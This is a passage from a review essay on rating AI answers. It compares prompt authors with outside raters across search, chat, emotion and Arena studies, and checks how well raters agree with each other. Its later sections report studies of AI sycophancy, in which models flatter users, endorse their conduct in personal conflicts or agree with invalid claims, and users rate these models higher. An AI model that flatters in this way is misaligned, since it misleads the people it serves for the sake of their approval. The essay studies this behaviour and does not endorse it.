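| Which would you want in the asker's place? | Borderline cases in InstructGPT | They bring different experiences to the task |
| Which do you prefer? | Community Alignment, from Zhang and colleagues | They have different tastes, which is what the researchers want to measure |
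| Which better follows the criteria? | *Aya Model* | The criteria are vague, or someone made a mistake |

### Judging for a described user

A collector can make the first question easier by telling raters something about the asker. For *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) had six graduate students compare AI answers to programming requests on behalf of a beginner who wanted detailed explanations or an experienced developer who wanted short, technical answers. They asked the students to judge only which answer suited that user, not whether the code was correct.

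On short prompts from a standard coding test, the students agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, with a kappa of 0.80. On prompts that an AI model had rewritten to include the user's situation and wishes, agreement fell to 40.0% and kappa to −0.17, which is worse than chance. Only 8 of the 32 comparisons used rewritten prompts, and the researchers call the result for those prompts inconclusive. The 94.4% is probably too high, because the researchers had already removed long answers and comparisons on which their AI judges disagreed too much.

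The students' comments help explain the drop. They called the work "difficult" and "exhaustive", and some admitted to skimming long answers. They also found it hard to check requests that they didn't share or fully understand, such as one for a particular kind of technical analysis. Malaviya and colleagues, by contrast, found that extra context slightly improved agreement. But their evaluators received short answers to follow-up questions, while the rewritten coding prompts asked for more and produced longer answers. More information about the asker probably helps when raters can use it quickly, but may not when it gives them more to check.

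Much of a user's profile will also be irrelevant to the request. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), three annotators judged 3,973 pairs of a user fact and a prompt, and rated the fact relevant only about 20% of the time. AI judges rated it relevant 40–60% of the time. An AI judge standing in for a described user may therefore give the description too much weight.

AI judges can still look more reliable than people. In the booking study, on pairs where neither side called a tie, they agreed with the human raters 76.3% of the time, while the humans agreed with each other 65.1% of the time. Random inconsistency, like that of the people who contradicted their own earlier choices, can produce numbers like these. If each person gives the typical outsider's verdict 77% of the time, two people will agree on about 65% of the pairs, while a judge who always gives that verdict will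 match each person 77% of the time. So the AI judges may just have been more consistent in giving the answer that most outsiders would give. As in *TaP*, the study compared them only with outsiders, and Shoaeinaeini and colleagues describe their measure as an observer's judgment of presumed satisfaction.

### Using several raters per item

The simplest use of extra raters is a majority vote. If each rater chooses correctly 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right about 78% of the time and a majority of five about 84%.

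Collecting several votes also lets researchers estimate how uncertain a result is. If only one person votes and prefers the formal draft, researchers can't tell whether the choice was easy or close. If seven people out of ten prefer it, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 10), or about 14 percentage points, so the share in the population they represent could plausibly be anywhere from just over 40% to nearly 100%. Even the most heavily rated prompts in Community Alignment may therefore give only a rough estimate of how opinion divides on one request, though researchers can get much more precise results by pooling many prompts.

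Collectors can also check whether raters are paying attention. During training, 9.4% of the tasks that Zhang's team set were attention tests, in which only one answer was relevant to the prompt. A request for a school science essay, for example, might come with one essay, a recipe, a joke and some text about booking a cruise. The team removed anyone who failed two of these tests, and more than 350 people in all for failing several quality checks. Subasic and colleagues instead tested the whole panel by mixing in random lines, along with paraphrases of the scriptwriter's lines. As they had hoped, the random lines scored lowest and the paraphrases highest.

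Tests like these are safer than removing the rater who disagrees most with the others, because unusual taste can't explain choosing a cruise booking when the request was for an essay. In a study of personal opinion, the rater who disagrees most may be careful and have unusual taste. Removing that person raises the agreement rate but discards information the researchers wanted.

For the same number of labels, using more raters per item means covering fewer items. Subasic's team collected 153,578 labels on about 30,700 AI-written lines, and could have covered five times as many lines with one rater each. One compromise is to have several people rate only a sample of the items. *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026) used three raters on each of 50 pairs of stories or other texts and one rater on each of 30 more pairs. Agreement between raters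 can be measured only on the first 50 pairs, but it gives some idea of how far to trust single raters doing similar work.

### When raters share a wrong guess

These checks compare raters with one another or test whether they are paying attention, so they can't detect a mistake that everyone makes. Suppose nine outsiders in ten would choose the formal draft for Dana. A single rater has a 10% chance of picking the warm draft she wanted, and the majority vote of five raters has less than a 1% chance. The extra raters improve the labels for the ninety tenants with ordinary landlords, but because they mostly agree, they make Dana's wrong label look certain.

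OpenAI chose its contractors partly by how often their judgments matched those of its researchers, with a rough cutoff of 75%, and this kind of selection can increase agreement among raters. But it can't be the main reason the contractors agreed, because a second group who took no screening test agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened group. Ouyang's team also trained reward models on ratings from four fifths of the contractors and tested them on the rest. The models predicted the choices of new contractors 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the contractors they were trained on, so the contractors evidently had similar tastes. That is encouraging for anyone who wants consistent labels, but it doesn't establish whether OpenAI's customers had the same tastes. Of the 19 contractors who answered a survey, about three quarters were under 35, and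 most came from the United States or Southeast Asia.

*PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of AI agents that operate a computer for someone, has more direct evidence. An AI program played each user and knew the full need behind the request. Two human annotators, who couldn't see the full need, rated how satisfied the user would be from the conversation, the final answer, the open web pages and any user profile. A separate AI judge also rated the results from outside the conversation. The annotators agreed better with this judge than with the program that played the user, partly because they and the judge were missing the same information. Their weighted kappas with the judge, which count near misses on the five-point scale as partial agreement, were 0.52 and 0.60. But the program's ratings were better at separating successful results from failed ones.

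A real user may misjudge an answer in different ways from a simulated one. But in at least one study that asked real users, outside raters also agreed with one another and still differed from the users. Hiring a sixth or seventh rater would not have revealed this difference, but a short note from the person who wrote the prompt about what the answer was for might have prevented it.

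## What outside raters miss

Web search companies pay people to judge the results for other people's queries, and these raters often have to guess what the searcher wanted. Kinney, Huffman and Zhai (2008), in *How evaluator domain expertise affects search result relevance judgments*, found that general raters disagreed about the meaning of specialist queries significantly more often than experts did. The general raters often seemed to give up and look for matching keywords. Experts would do better, but they would still have to guess what the searcher wanted.

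### Search results judged by the person who searched

In *Differences in Search Engine Evaluations Between Query Owners and Non-Owners*, Chouldechova (Stanford) and Mease (Google) (2013) directly tested people who had written the queries. They couldn't trace the people behind the queries in Google's logs, so seven times over 19 weeks they invited a large pool of paid raters in the United States to look through their own Google history and submit one query they had typed for personal reasons. This gave them 23,530 queries whose authors, or "owners", they could consult.

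They then ran six experiments. Raters saw a query and two lists of ten results side by side, and either picked the list they would prefer if they had typed the query or said they had no preference. Each query went to its owner and to five other people from the same pool. The screen didn't show whose query it was, though owners might remember their own. Since the same people were owners of some queries and outsiders for others, a difference between the two roles is unlikely to come from skill or effort.

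In five of the experiments, the researchers built the lists so that one should be better, assuming that Google's own ordering is better, on average, than any reshuffled version of it.

| Experiment | Better list | Worse list | Owners needed | Outsiders needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Google's 1st result, then its 12th to 20th | The 1st, then the 42nd to 50th | 19 | 24 |
| 2 | Google's top ten | The top ten with two of the results in places 2–5 swapped with two in places 6–10 | 191 | 322 |
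| 3 | Google's top ten | The 11th and 12th results moved up to places 2 and 3 | 60 | 60 |
| 4 | The 1st, then the 12th to 20th | The same list with the 21st result inserted in fifth place | 1,381 | 1,545 |
| 5 | The top ten for a query of five or more words | The top ten for the same query without its third word | 24 | 43 |

The last two columns give the smallest number of ratings that would show a statistically significant preference for the better list. Owners never needed more ratings than outsiders, and in two experiments they needed over 40% fewer.

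The researchers scored each choice of the better list as +1, no preference as 0, and the worse list as −1. Owners had a higher average score in all five experiments, but the gap was small (0.003 to 0.049) and statistically significant only in the first, second and fifth. In the first experiment, owners picked the worse list about as often as outsiders did but were less likely to have no preference. In the fifth, they picked the worse list less often. One query in that experiment, "Chase Freedom Mastercard double warranty", had the word "Mastercard" removed. An owner would know whether that word mattered, but an outsider might find both lists plausible.

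### Why a small gap saves many ratings

A gap of 0.04 sounds too small to worry about, but the number of ratings needed depends on the square of the average score. The 95% confidence interval around an average of *n* scores is

$$\text{mean} \pm \frac{C}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad C = 1.96 \times \text{standard deviation of the scores}$$

To conclude that people prefer the better list, researchers need the whole interval to lie above zero. The mean must therefore be larger than C/√n, which rearranges to

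$$n > \left(\frac{C}{\text{mean}}\right)^2$$

If 50% of outsiders pick the better list, 20% have no preference and 30% pick the worse one, their mean score is 0.20 and the standard deviation is about 0.87. C is then about 1.71, and the researchers need about 73 ratings. If owners split 52%, 20% and 28%, their mean is 0.24 and the researchers need about 50 ratings. That is about a third fewer, though only two raters in a hundred have switched from the worse list to the better one.

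These are minimums. A team that collects exactly that many ratings will get a significant result only about half the time, because the average in a new sample is as likely to fall below its expected value as above it. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the team needs about twice as many ratings, whether they come from owners or outsiders, so the proportional saving stays the same.

Using owners reduces the number of ratings needed most when the two things being compared are close. In the first experiment, outsiders needed only 24 ratings, and owners would need five fewer. In the second, which only moved a few results around, owners would need 131 fewer. Developers want to know which of two versions of a chat model is better, and the versions often differ about as subtly as those lists did.

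### Whose idea of better?

The weak point of the five experiments is that they define "better" as closer to Google's ranking, and Google employed one of the researchers. Google's order may well be best on average, but the person who wrote a particular query can have good reasons to prefer the other list. Suppose Dana searches for "moving out letter to landlord" because she wants a friendly example. Google puts legal templates first, since most people who type those words need one. If a reshuffled list moved a friendly letter from eighth place to third, Dana would pick that list and the researchers would score her choice as −1.

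This scoring gives owners no credit for needs that differ from the typical searcher's. Their higher scores therefore probably come from understanding the words of the query better, and the experiments may understate how much owners know about their own needs.

Owners might also have recognized results they had seen before. The researchers designed the first experiment to rule this out by using two lists that didn't look like Google's original page beyond the top result, and owners still did significantly better. In the second and fifth experiments, the better list was Google's current top ten, so familiarity may account for part of the gap there.

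The sixth experiment, which doesn't rely on Google's ranking being right, used 4,420 of the queries to compare two versions of Google's search algorithm, one with a real change that the company was considering. Human raters had previously disliked the change, while live traffic data, which reflect how real users behave, looked much more neutral. In the new experiment, outsiders again disliked the change and owners were about neutral, so owners' ratings matched the live data more closely. This is the study's best evidence that owners represent real users better, but it is a single case. Google didn't let the researchers reveal the change or show the traffic data, and they admitted that readers had little reason to be convinced.

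The data limit the results in two other ways. Only 39% to 55% of the queries in each experiment had verdicts from both the owner and at least one outsider, and owners drop out of longer projects too. The queries also had about half as many spelling mistakes as a random sample from Google's logs, which probably made them easier for outsiders to understand, so the gap on ordinary queries could be larger. However, an earlier study of the TREC search evaluations found that using topic authors as judges made little difference to how search systems compared.

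### Raters who talk until they agree

Chu, Ai and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search*, studied whole conversations. For 45 days from November 2021, 51 students and staff at a university asked a chat-based search service their own questions. Software wasn't good enough to run the service, so 25 other people did the searches and typed the replies. The users rated each reply and each conversation from 0 to 4.

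The researchers then asked nine outsiders, working in groups of three, to put themselves in the user's place and rate the conversations. If the three disagreed, they first reconsidered knowing only that they had disagreed, then saw one another's ratings, and finally met to discuss the conversation and settle on a grade. As a cheaper alternative to the meeting, one of the researchers read the raters' written reasons and chose the grade.

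| Stage | Agreement among the three outsiders (Fleiss' kappa) | Same grade as the user |
|---|---|---|
| Independent ratings | −0.13 | 33% |
| After looking again | 0.18 | 31% |
| After seeing the other ratings | 0.40 | 36% |
| After discussion | 0.96 | 35% |
| Researcher decides from the written reasons | One judge, so no figure | 38% |

After discussion, the outside raters went from agreeing less than chance would predict to agreeing almost perfectly, but their ratings were hardly any closer to the user's. Discussion can correct a misreading of the transcript, but it can't supply information that none of the three raters has.

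The 33% probably makes outsiders look worse than they were, because the researchers sent back only the conversations on which the raters had disagreed. The first round gives a better picture. When all three outsiders independently gave the same grade, the user gave that grade too in 62% of conversations. When two agreed and one dissented, the user sided with the pair 48% of the time and with the dissenter 37%. Agreement between raters who haven't conferred is therefore some evidence of the user's view, but it is much weaker evidence once they have talked, because they are no longer judging separately. Keeping only the final grade discards the more informative first ratings, including the dissents.

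Some of the mismatch came only from how people read the grade labels. Grade 3 meant satisfied and grade 4 highly satisfied, and people disagreed about where one ended and the other began. When the researchers merged the two grades, outsiders matched the user 62% of the time at first and 63% after discussion. The researchers also took pairs of conversations that the same user had graded differently and checked whether outsiders ranked them in the same order. Outsiders did so 71% or 77% of the time at first, and 71% or 72% after discussion, depending on how the researchers combined the ratings.

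Chu's team examined 33 conversations in which the user's rating and the outside raters' differed by at least two grades. The user was less satisfied in 29 of them. The researchers found no explanation for eight of the 33. Length was the most common reason in the other 25, accounting for 13 of them. Users found the replies too short in eight conversations and too long in three, and outside raters found them too short in two. Users also complained about replies that were off topic, one-sided, out of date or rude.

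Outside raters understandably miss whether an answer has the right amount of detail, because that depends on what the user already knows and how much time they have, and the transcript rarely shows either. Two users also complained that the replies came too slowly, which bothers someone waiting for an answer much more than someone reading the conversation later.

### More raters, same blind spot

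A collector who sees low agreement will usually add raters. This makes the average steadier, by an amount that researchers can calculate from a single rater's reliability, meaning the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between the items. If one rater's reliability is *R*, the reliability of the average of *k* raters is

$$R_k = \frac{R}{R + (1 - R)/k}$$

Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026), in *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, used this approach on 200 conversations in which one person recommended films to another. They paid 124 people to answer 18 questions about the conversations from the point of view of the person looking for a film. Reliability for satisfaction was 0.30 with one rater and 0.69 with about five raters per conversation. By the formula, 20 raters would bring it to about 0.90.

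Adding raters can bring the figure arbitrarily close to 1, but the formula includes nothing from the person who wanted a film. Müller's team measured only how well outsiders agreed with one another. They acknowledge that researchers have mostly not tested whether an outsider can tell from a transcript what a user felt.

Their results do suggest where outsiders struggle. Even with about five raters, reliability was only 0.41 for how human the recommender seemed and 0.47 for rapport. The raters also gave similar scores for satisfaction, trust and willingness to buy, which the researchers attribute to a halo effect, where a rater's overall impression influences every answer. Asking outsiders many separate questions may therefore reveal little beyond their overall impression.

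### Guessing what someone felt or thought

*Authors Should Label Their Own Documents* (Ma, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) compared consensus with authors' own answers, using a product-recommending chatbot run by a company called Echo Group. Shortly after a user sent a message, a pop-up asked about their mood or motive and offered four answers written by an AI model. When one user typed "How to make a blanket?", the pop-up asked why and offered the options to relax, as a gift, for personal use, and out of curiosity. This private context is useful because someone making a gift probably wants different advice from someone who is merely curious.

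Outsiders then read the conversation and guessed which answer the user had picked. Three crowd workers and three language models guessed on each of the 1,962 questions. The researchers also recruited 30 people they knew or heard of through others, and called them experts. Three of these experts answered each of 300 questions.

| Outsiders | Matched the user | Kappa among themselves | Matched the user when all three agreed |
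|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 33% | 0.07 | 37% (262 questions) |
| Experts | 42–43% | 0.12 | 63% (46 questions) |
| Language models | 42–43% | 0.36 | 51% (746 questions) |

Random guessing would match the user 25% of the time. The language models agreed with one another far more than the experts did, but were no better at guessing what the user had said. Crowd workers were barely better when they were unanimous. Unanimous experts did much better, as unanimous outsiders had in Chu's first round. But with only 46 questions, the experts' true rate could be anywhere from about 50% to nearly 80%.

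The crowd workers probably did badly partly because they rushed. They took about nine minutes to answer 30 questions, too little time to read all the conversations. Users earned eight cents per answer, so some may have clicked at random. But a language model predicted a user's next answer better from five of that user's other answers than from outsiders' guesses at those answers. The largest model tested was 46.9% accurate with the user's own answers, 43.6% with the experts' guesses and 40.8% with the crowd workers'. Random clicking wouldn't produce that difference, though it is modest. Several of the researchers work for Echo Group, which offers a service for collecting labels from authors, so they have a commercial interest in the findings.

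*Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* found a similar gap in 729 social media posts by 123 people. The writers marked which of 27 emotions each of their posts expressed, or chose "neutral". Three outsiders who shared the writer's age group, gender and race also labelled each post, as did three who differed on at least two of those traits. Averaged across the emotions, the outsiders who resembled the writer found only 29% of the labels the writer had given, and the others found 24%. When outsiders named an emotion, the writer had named it too less than 40% of the time.

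The study combines these two kinds of error in an F1 score, which is 1 when a rater finds every label and adds no wrong ones. Outsiders with a background similar to the author's scored 0.32, slightly better than the 0.28 for dissimilar outsiders, but they still missed most of what the author reported. Language models scored 0.40, mainly because they found half of the author's labels.

Outsiders did best when the emotion was in the words, as in posts that included "happy" or "thank you". They did badly on posts such as "Introducing Toki!:) He's a ringneck dove", which the author had marked with love, excitement and optimism. *Understanding Annotator Perception* (Yeo and Jaidka, 2025) also reports that outsiders' readings of a writer's psychological state often differ from the writer's own.

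Opinions are somewhat easier to guess. In *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, Dong, Hu and Collier (2024) gave crowd workers a profile of a person who had answered an American opinion survey and asked which of two answers that person had given. The majority vote of three workers was right on 63.3% of 300 questions and GPT-4 was right on 62.3%, compared with 50% for random guessing. When the workers said they were confident, they were right 71% of the time, but that was on only 42 questions.

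### Evidence from chat answers

Dong and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on real choices between chat answers. They gave it the profiles of PRISM participants and asked which of two answers each person had preferred. It was right 72.8% of the time. Its overall accuracy stayed at about 73% when the researchers removed everything from the profiles except religion, which they considered relatively unimportant, so the other details apparently added little.

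GPT-4 needed little information about the person. Dong's team think that many of the pairs contained one answer that was plainly better, and that most people would have picked it. This favors outside rating, because much of what prompt authors want is what anyone would want. But a study can also report high agreement on such pairs without testing whether the judge knows anything about the author. Pairs on which people disagree would test that better.

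GPT-4 may have had little room to improve. The participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* contradicted themselves so often that even a perfect guesser would match a single vote only about 80% of the time. If PRISM participants were about as inconsistent, 73% is fairly close to the limit, but nobody measured their consistency, so this is only a guess. In the studies of emotions and search, some of the outsiders' apparent mistakes may also be the author's own slips.

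In *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (Numaya, Moriya and colleagues, 2025), 39 people talked to GPT-4o or Meta's Llama 3.1 about either an emotional experience or a topic such as the piano. Afterwards they rated how much they had liked the conversation and how closely the model's style matched their own. For 96 of the conversations, three human outsiders answered the same questions as if they were the user.

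Users who felt that the model wrote like them tended to like the conversation more, with a correlation of 0.75 for emotional conversations and 0.67 for the others. Outside raters' judgments of that similarity were only weakly related to how much the user liked the conversation, and had no clear relation to the user's own sense of similarity. In one conversation, a user who was excited about moving out west gave the lowest possible score for both enjoyment and style, while the outside raters gave an average of 3.67 out of 5 for both.

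The strong link in the users' ratings may be partly a halo effect, because each user answered both questions in one sitting and general dislike would lower both scores. The outsiders also agreed so little with one another that their average was noisy, which would weaken any link with the user's view. Even so, the study suggests that outsiders have trouble judging whether a model's style suits the person it is talking to.

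In *PersonaCUABench*, AI programs played the users. Each program received an instruction and a personal profile, then phrased the request as that person would. An automatic check compared the AI agent's work with the original instruction, and the simulated user rated the work from 1 to 5.

When the agent fully completed the task by the official standard, these simulated users gave the top rating 62.7% of the time, compared with 84.1% when the program simulating the user passed on the instruction unchanged and had no profile. An attempt could also fail the automatic check and still satisfy the user. One simulated user wanted to confirm a price before an offer went out, so the agent stopped before sending it. The check recorded a failure, but the user gave it 5 out of 5. Such requested stops made up 11.2% of the cases in which an attempt scored lower than it did with the original instruction.

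The simulation also suggests that unspoken needs do limited damage. Only 17.1% of the lower-scoring attempts lost points purely because of requirements the user never mentioned. In 59.9%, the agent acted on what the user said but still got something wrong, which an outsider who read the conversation carefully could often have noticed. However, an AI program may misjudge what people leave unsaid, and the researchers warn that simulated ratings can't replace feedback from real users.

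### How far search and emotion results carry over

The table below corrects these studies' results for chance agreement, much as kappa does. The last column shows each judge's score on a scale from 0% (random guessing) to 100% (always matching the author).

| What the outsider guessed | Judge | Correct | Random guessing | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user's mood or motive, in Ma and colleagues | Crowd workers | 33% | 25% | 11% |
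| A user's mood or motive, in Ma and colleagues | Experts | 42–43% | 25% | About 23% |
| A survey opinion, in Dong and colleagues | Majority of three crowd workers | 63% | 50% | 27% |
| A choice between two chat answers, in Dong and colleagues | GPT-4 | 73% | 50% | 46% |

Outsiders probably miss less about chat answers than emotion studies suggest. People in those studies had to name someone else's private feeling, while a chat rater only has to say which text serves the person better, and the quality of the text helps a great deal with that. The last row comes from an AI judge, though, and the pairs may have been easy to tell apart. GPT-4 did about as well as crowd workers on survey opinions, so human outsiders might roughly match it on chat answers too, but Dong's team didn't test that.

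The search study is closer in form, because raters chose between two options on behalf of the person who asked. The direction of its findings probably holds for chat, and the sample-size rule works for any set of scores. The sizes of the gaps are less likely to carry over. Chat prompts usually say more than search queries, which should help outsiders. But some chat answers, such as a message to a landlord, have to sound like the person who asked for them, unlike a list of links. Search owners also picked queries from their history, so many already knew what had turned out to be useful, while someone voting on Arena has usually only just read the answers.

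The gap between authors and outsiders therefore probably varies a lot between prompts. It should be small for a maths problem or a factual question, since a careful outsider can check the answer, and much larger for personal messages, advice, and anything that depends on how much the asker already knows. Chouldechova and Mease expected outsiders to become less useful as search engines tailored results to each person, perhaps even useless for many experiments. Chat models that store information about their users raise the same problem, because an outsider who can't see that information can't easily tell whether the model used it well.

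Apart from the search experiments, these studies mostly treat the author's answer as the correct one. This is reasonable for a mood or an opinion, but riskier for chat answers, which often contain facts that the author can get wrong, as Dana did with her notice period.

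## Where authors' own ratings go wrong

For their 2024 paper, Chiang and colleagues tested how far they could trust Arena's votes by having a sample of battles judged again. They randomly drew 160 battles between GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's leading model, and Meta's much weaker Llama 2 13B, and apparently another 160 between GPT-4 Turbo and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. Berkeley graduate students, whom the team called experts, judged the answers blind, checking facts with a search engine and spending three to five minutes on each battle.

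Users agreed with an expert in 73% to 83% of the battles, while the experts agreed with each other in 90% of the Llama 2 battles and 79% of the GPT-3.5 battles. Chiang's team attributed the experts' disagreements to prompts with no single right answer. They estimated that users agreed with experts 5 to 10 percentage points less often than experts agreed with each other, and attributed this gap mostly to users making mistakes or overlooking factual errors.

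These agreement rates look better than they are, because GPT-4 Turbo won most of the battles whoever judged them. Against Llama 2 it won 81.2% of the users' votes and 89.4% of the first expert's. Two people voting at random in those proportions would agree 74.6% of the time, slightly more often than the users and that expert did. The table below gives the agreement expected by chance, and kappa, for each pair of judges.

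| GPT-4 Turbo's opponent | Judges | Agreement rate | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | Users and Expert 1 | 72.8% | 74.6% | −0.07 |
| Llama 2 13B | Users and Expert 2 | 77.8% | 73.0% | 0.18 |
| Llama 2 13B | Expert 1 and Expert 2 | 89.8% | 79.1% | 0.51 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Users and Expert 1 | 73.8% | 67.1% | 0.20 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Users and Expert 2 | 83.1% | 70.7% | 0.42 |
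| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Expert 1 and Expert 2 | 79.4% | 75.6% | 0.16 |

In the GPT-3.5 battles, Expert 2 agreed with the users more than with the other expert, so the last two columns don't show experts sharing one standard that users fail to meet. The figures in those columns are rough, because the samples are small and every verdict was counted as a win or a loss.

GPT-4 Turbo won a smaller share of users' votes than of experts' votes. Against Llama 2, it won 81.2% of the users' votes but 89.4% and 86.9% of the experts'. Against GPT-3.5, it won 76.3% of the users' votes but 82.5% and 89.4% of the experts'. Careless clicking would have this effect, because random votes pull any win rate toward 50%. The Llama 2 result is what we would see if 82% of users voted like the average expert and 18% clicked at random.

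Private context would have the same effect if it were unrelated to which model was stronger. Dana has a good reason to want the short, warm draft, and sometimes the weaker model will have written it.

### Later checks, and a much harsher one

*BigCodeArena* (2025) runs a similar site, where users vote on programs written by AI models, and has checked those votes. Two experienced programmers ran the code from 470 conversations and picked the better answer in each. They agreed with the users 80.4% and 86.0% of the time, and with each other 83.2% of the time. The kappas were 0.61 and 0.72 with the users and 0.67 between the programmers, so the programmers agreed with the users about as well as with each other. Someone who asks for a program can usually run it and see whether it works, which probably leaves less room for both hidden errors and private context.

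Agreement was lower on *Search Arena* (2025), where people compare models that search the web. Three experts agreed with the users on 68% of 100 samples after excluding ties, compared with 50% for random guessing. For *GeoArena* (2025), which tests reasoning about places from images, an expert with access to maps and a search engine agreed with the crowd 78% of the time on average.

*SciArena* (2025), which describes a site for questions about scientific literature, checked whether 133 votes from the public were defensible. It found that 98 were clearly reasonable, 23 were acceptable although another choice would have been too, and 12 were wrong, an error rate of 9%. If the checkers had instead voted again and split evenly on the 23 ambiguous cases, they would have disagreed with about 18% of the votes, and a reader might have taken all of those disagreements for mistakes. Asking whether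 a vote is defensible takes no more work than asking for a new vote, and the answer is easier to interpret.

Surge AI, a company that sells expert ratings, was much harsher in an undated post. Its staff reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one example, the voter preferred an answer that put a line from *The Wizard of Oz* in the wrong scene. In another, the winning answer treated a 9-inch round cake pan as the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The round pan covers about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117, and it is hard to imagine a private reason to prefer an answer that gets this wrong.

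The examples are convincing, but the 52% is hard to interpret. Surge gives almost no detail about its method, such as how it chose the votes or counted ties. Two people choosing at random between two answers would disagree half the time, so taken literally, the figure would mean Arena's votes are no better than chance. In the other relabelling studies, experts disagreed with 14% to 32% of the votes. Surge may have used models that were more closely matched, or counted a difference between "tie" and a narrow win as a disagreement. It also has a commercial reason to find fault with unpaid voters.

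### Liking an answer that didn't help

Relabelling compares one person's opinion with another's. Some experiments instead measure how an answer affected the person who asked, and compare that with their rating.

In a 2022 experiment by Lee and colleagues, 350 paid workers each tried to solve one of five crossword puzzles with help from one of four AI models, then rated how helpful the model had been. TextDavinci, an OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, got the highest ratings on all five puzzles. But its users filled in significantly more correct letters on only one puzzle, and did significantly worse on another.

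TextBabbage, a smaller model, was rated slightly more helpful than two others that hadn't been trained to follow instructions. But its users got 47% of the crossword letters right, compared with 55% and 56% for users of those two. It once answered that the United States had won the 2018 World Cup. Lee's team suspected that people mistook fluent, confident misinformation for help, even though wrong answers often don't fit the grid, which could have alerted them. The ratings did contain some information, because TextDavinci was rated most helpful and its users were also the most accurate across all the puzzles, at 63%.

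Those models are long obsolete, and models now make far fewer blunders of that kind. Recent research has focused on sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to agree with and flatter users. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. They instructed one to put accuracy ahead of agreement, one to flatter mildly and one to flatter strongly, and left the fourth unchanged. In a test that repeatedly challenged the model's answers, the accurate version scored 81.9%, the unchanged version 59.6% and the strong flatterer 8.7%.

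Naveed and Fain then had 200 people discuss policy questions with one of the versions, and 198 others get feedback on emails they were writing, including a complaint to a property manager about a noisy neighbour. Participants found the accurate version significantly less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and trusted it less than the ordinary one. An AI grader that wasn't told which version had commented on each email rated the finished emails about equally good across versions. Only the participants could know how respected they felt, but their ratings shouldn't be treated as a measure of accuracy or of how much the feedback improved the email.

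Flattery can do more damage when the subject is the author's own behaviour. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model. One version of the model endorsed what the person had done, and the other did not. People rated the flattering model's answers about 9% higher in quality and trusted it more. The flattering model also left them more convinced that they had been in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. The version published in *Science* in March 2026 expanded the work to three experiments with 2,405 participants.

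In another experiment by Cheng's team, 804 people read about somebody else's conflict and answered as if it were theirs. They also rated the flattering reply about 9% higher, so an outsider who imagines being the author may be just as easy to flatter. It is less certain that the people in these conflicts were in the wrong, because the team based the scenarios on posts whose writers Reddit users had blamed after hearing only one side of the story.

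Evidence also suggests that people don't want unlimited flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, had 1,500 people make decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give away, sometimes after talking to an AI model. The ordinary model gave 63% more arguments for what the person was already inclined to do than against it. Its advice still brought people with opposite inclinations closer together and made them more accurate on tasks with a right answer. When the researchers made the model more flattering, people found it less useful and less enjoyable.

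These results are compatible if people like about as much agreement as ordinary models already provide. Naveed and Fain's participants didn't rate either flattering version above the ordinary one, and Cheng's team compared a flattering model with one that withheld approval. Votes are therefore probably least reliable when one answer corrects the prompt's author and the other agrees with them.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, looked for this pattern in existing preference labels. They had an AI model grade how agreeable each answer was and whether the claims in the prompt were correct. In Arena votes, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 28.4% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 19.8%, a margin of 8.6 points. In the remaining pairs, the two answers were equally agreeable. In Community Alignment, where annotators give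 a personal opinion and often judge answers to prompts that the researchers set, the margin was only 1.5 points.

The difference was much larger for moral or interpersonal claims that the grader considered invalid, such as a bad justification for how someone had treated a friend. On these claims, raters in Arena favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while the outside raters in Community Alignment favoured the less agreeable one by 2.3 points. In HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset whose paid workers chose as if they had written the requests, the margin for the more agreeable answer was 3.4 points. The margin in Arena also rose with the stakes, from 7.8 points on trivial matters to 16.3 on serious ones.

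We would expect this if people enjoy agreement more when it is about themselves. But the datasets differ in their prompts, models and instructions as well as their judges, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of being the author. The grader also had only the text, and couldn't know what had happened between the user and the friend. Arena voters also liked agreement when it was deserved, by a margin of 14.2 points on correct factual claims.

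Untrained outsiders can also miss this problem. For *What Users Cannot See* (2026), Chi, Ganesan and colleagues generated replies to distressed Reddit posts in the style of a friend, a therapist or an ordinary chat model. Two annotators with clinical training marked where a reply endorsed the poster's interpretation of events or judgment of other people, which can entrench a harmful view. Friend-style replies did this most. A majority of ordinary raters noticed the endorsement in only 18 of the 30 cases that both annotators had marked. The ordinary raters also rated the three styles about equally helpful.

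Those raters had not written the posts, so the study doesn't show what the posters would have noticed. The clinically trained annotators also agreed with each other only moderately about endorsement (kappa of 0.40). Chi's team points out that endorsing someone's account can be appropriate, for example when others have treated them unfairly. Often only the poster knows whether that happened.

### Careless clicks and arbitrary choices

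Some voters don't bother to compare the answers. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, call these votes apathetic and distinguish them from arbitrary votes, in which a careful voter chooses between answers with no clear winner. They replaced some of 55,000 Arena votes on 64 models with random ones to see how the rankings of three models would change. With 10% random votes, one model rose five places, another fell five and the third didn't move. Nobody knows what share of Arena's real votes are apathetic.

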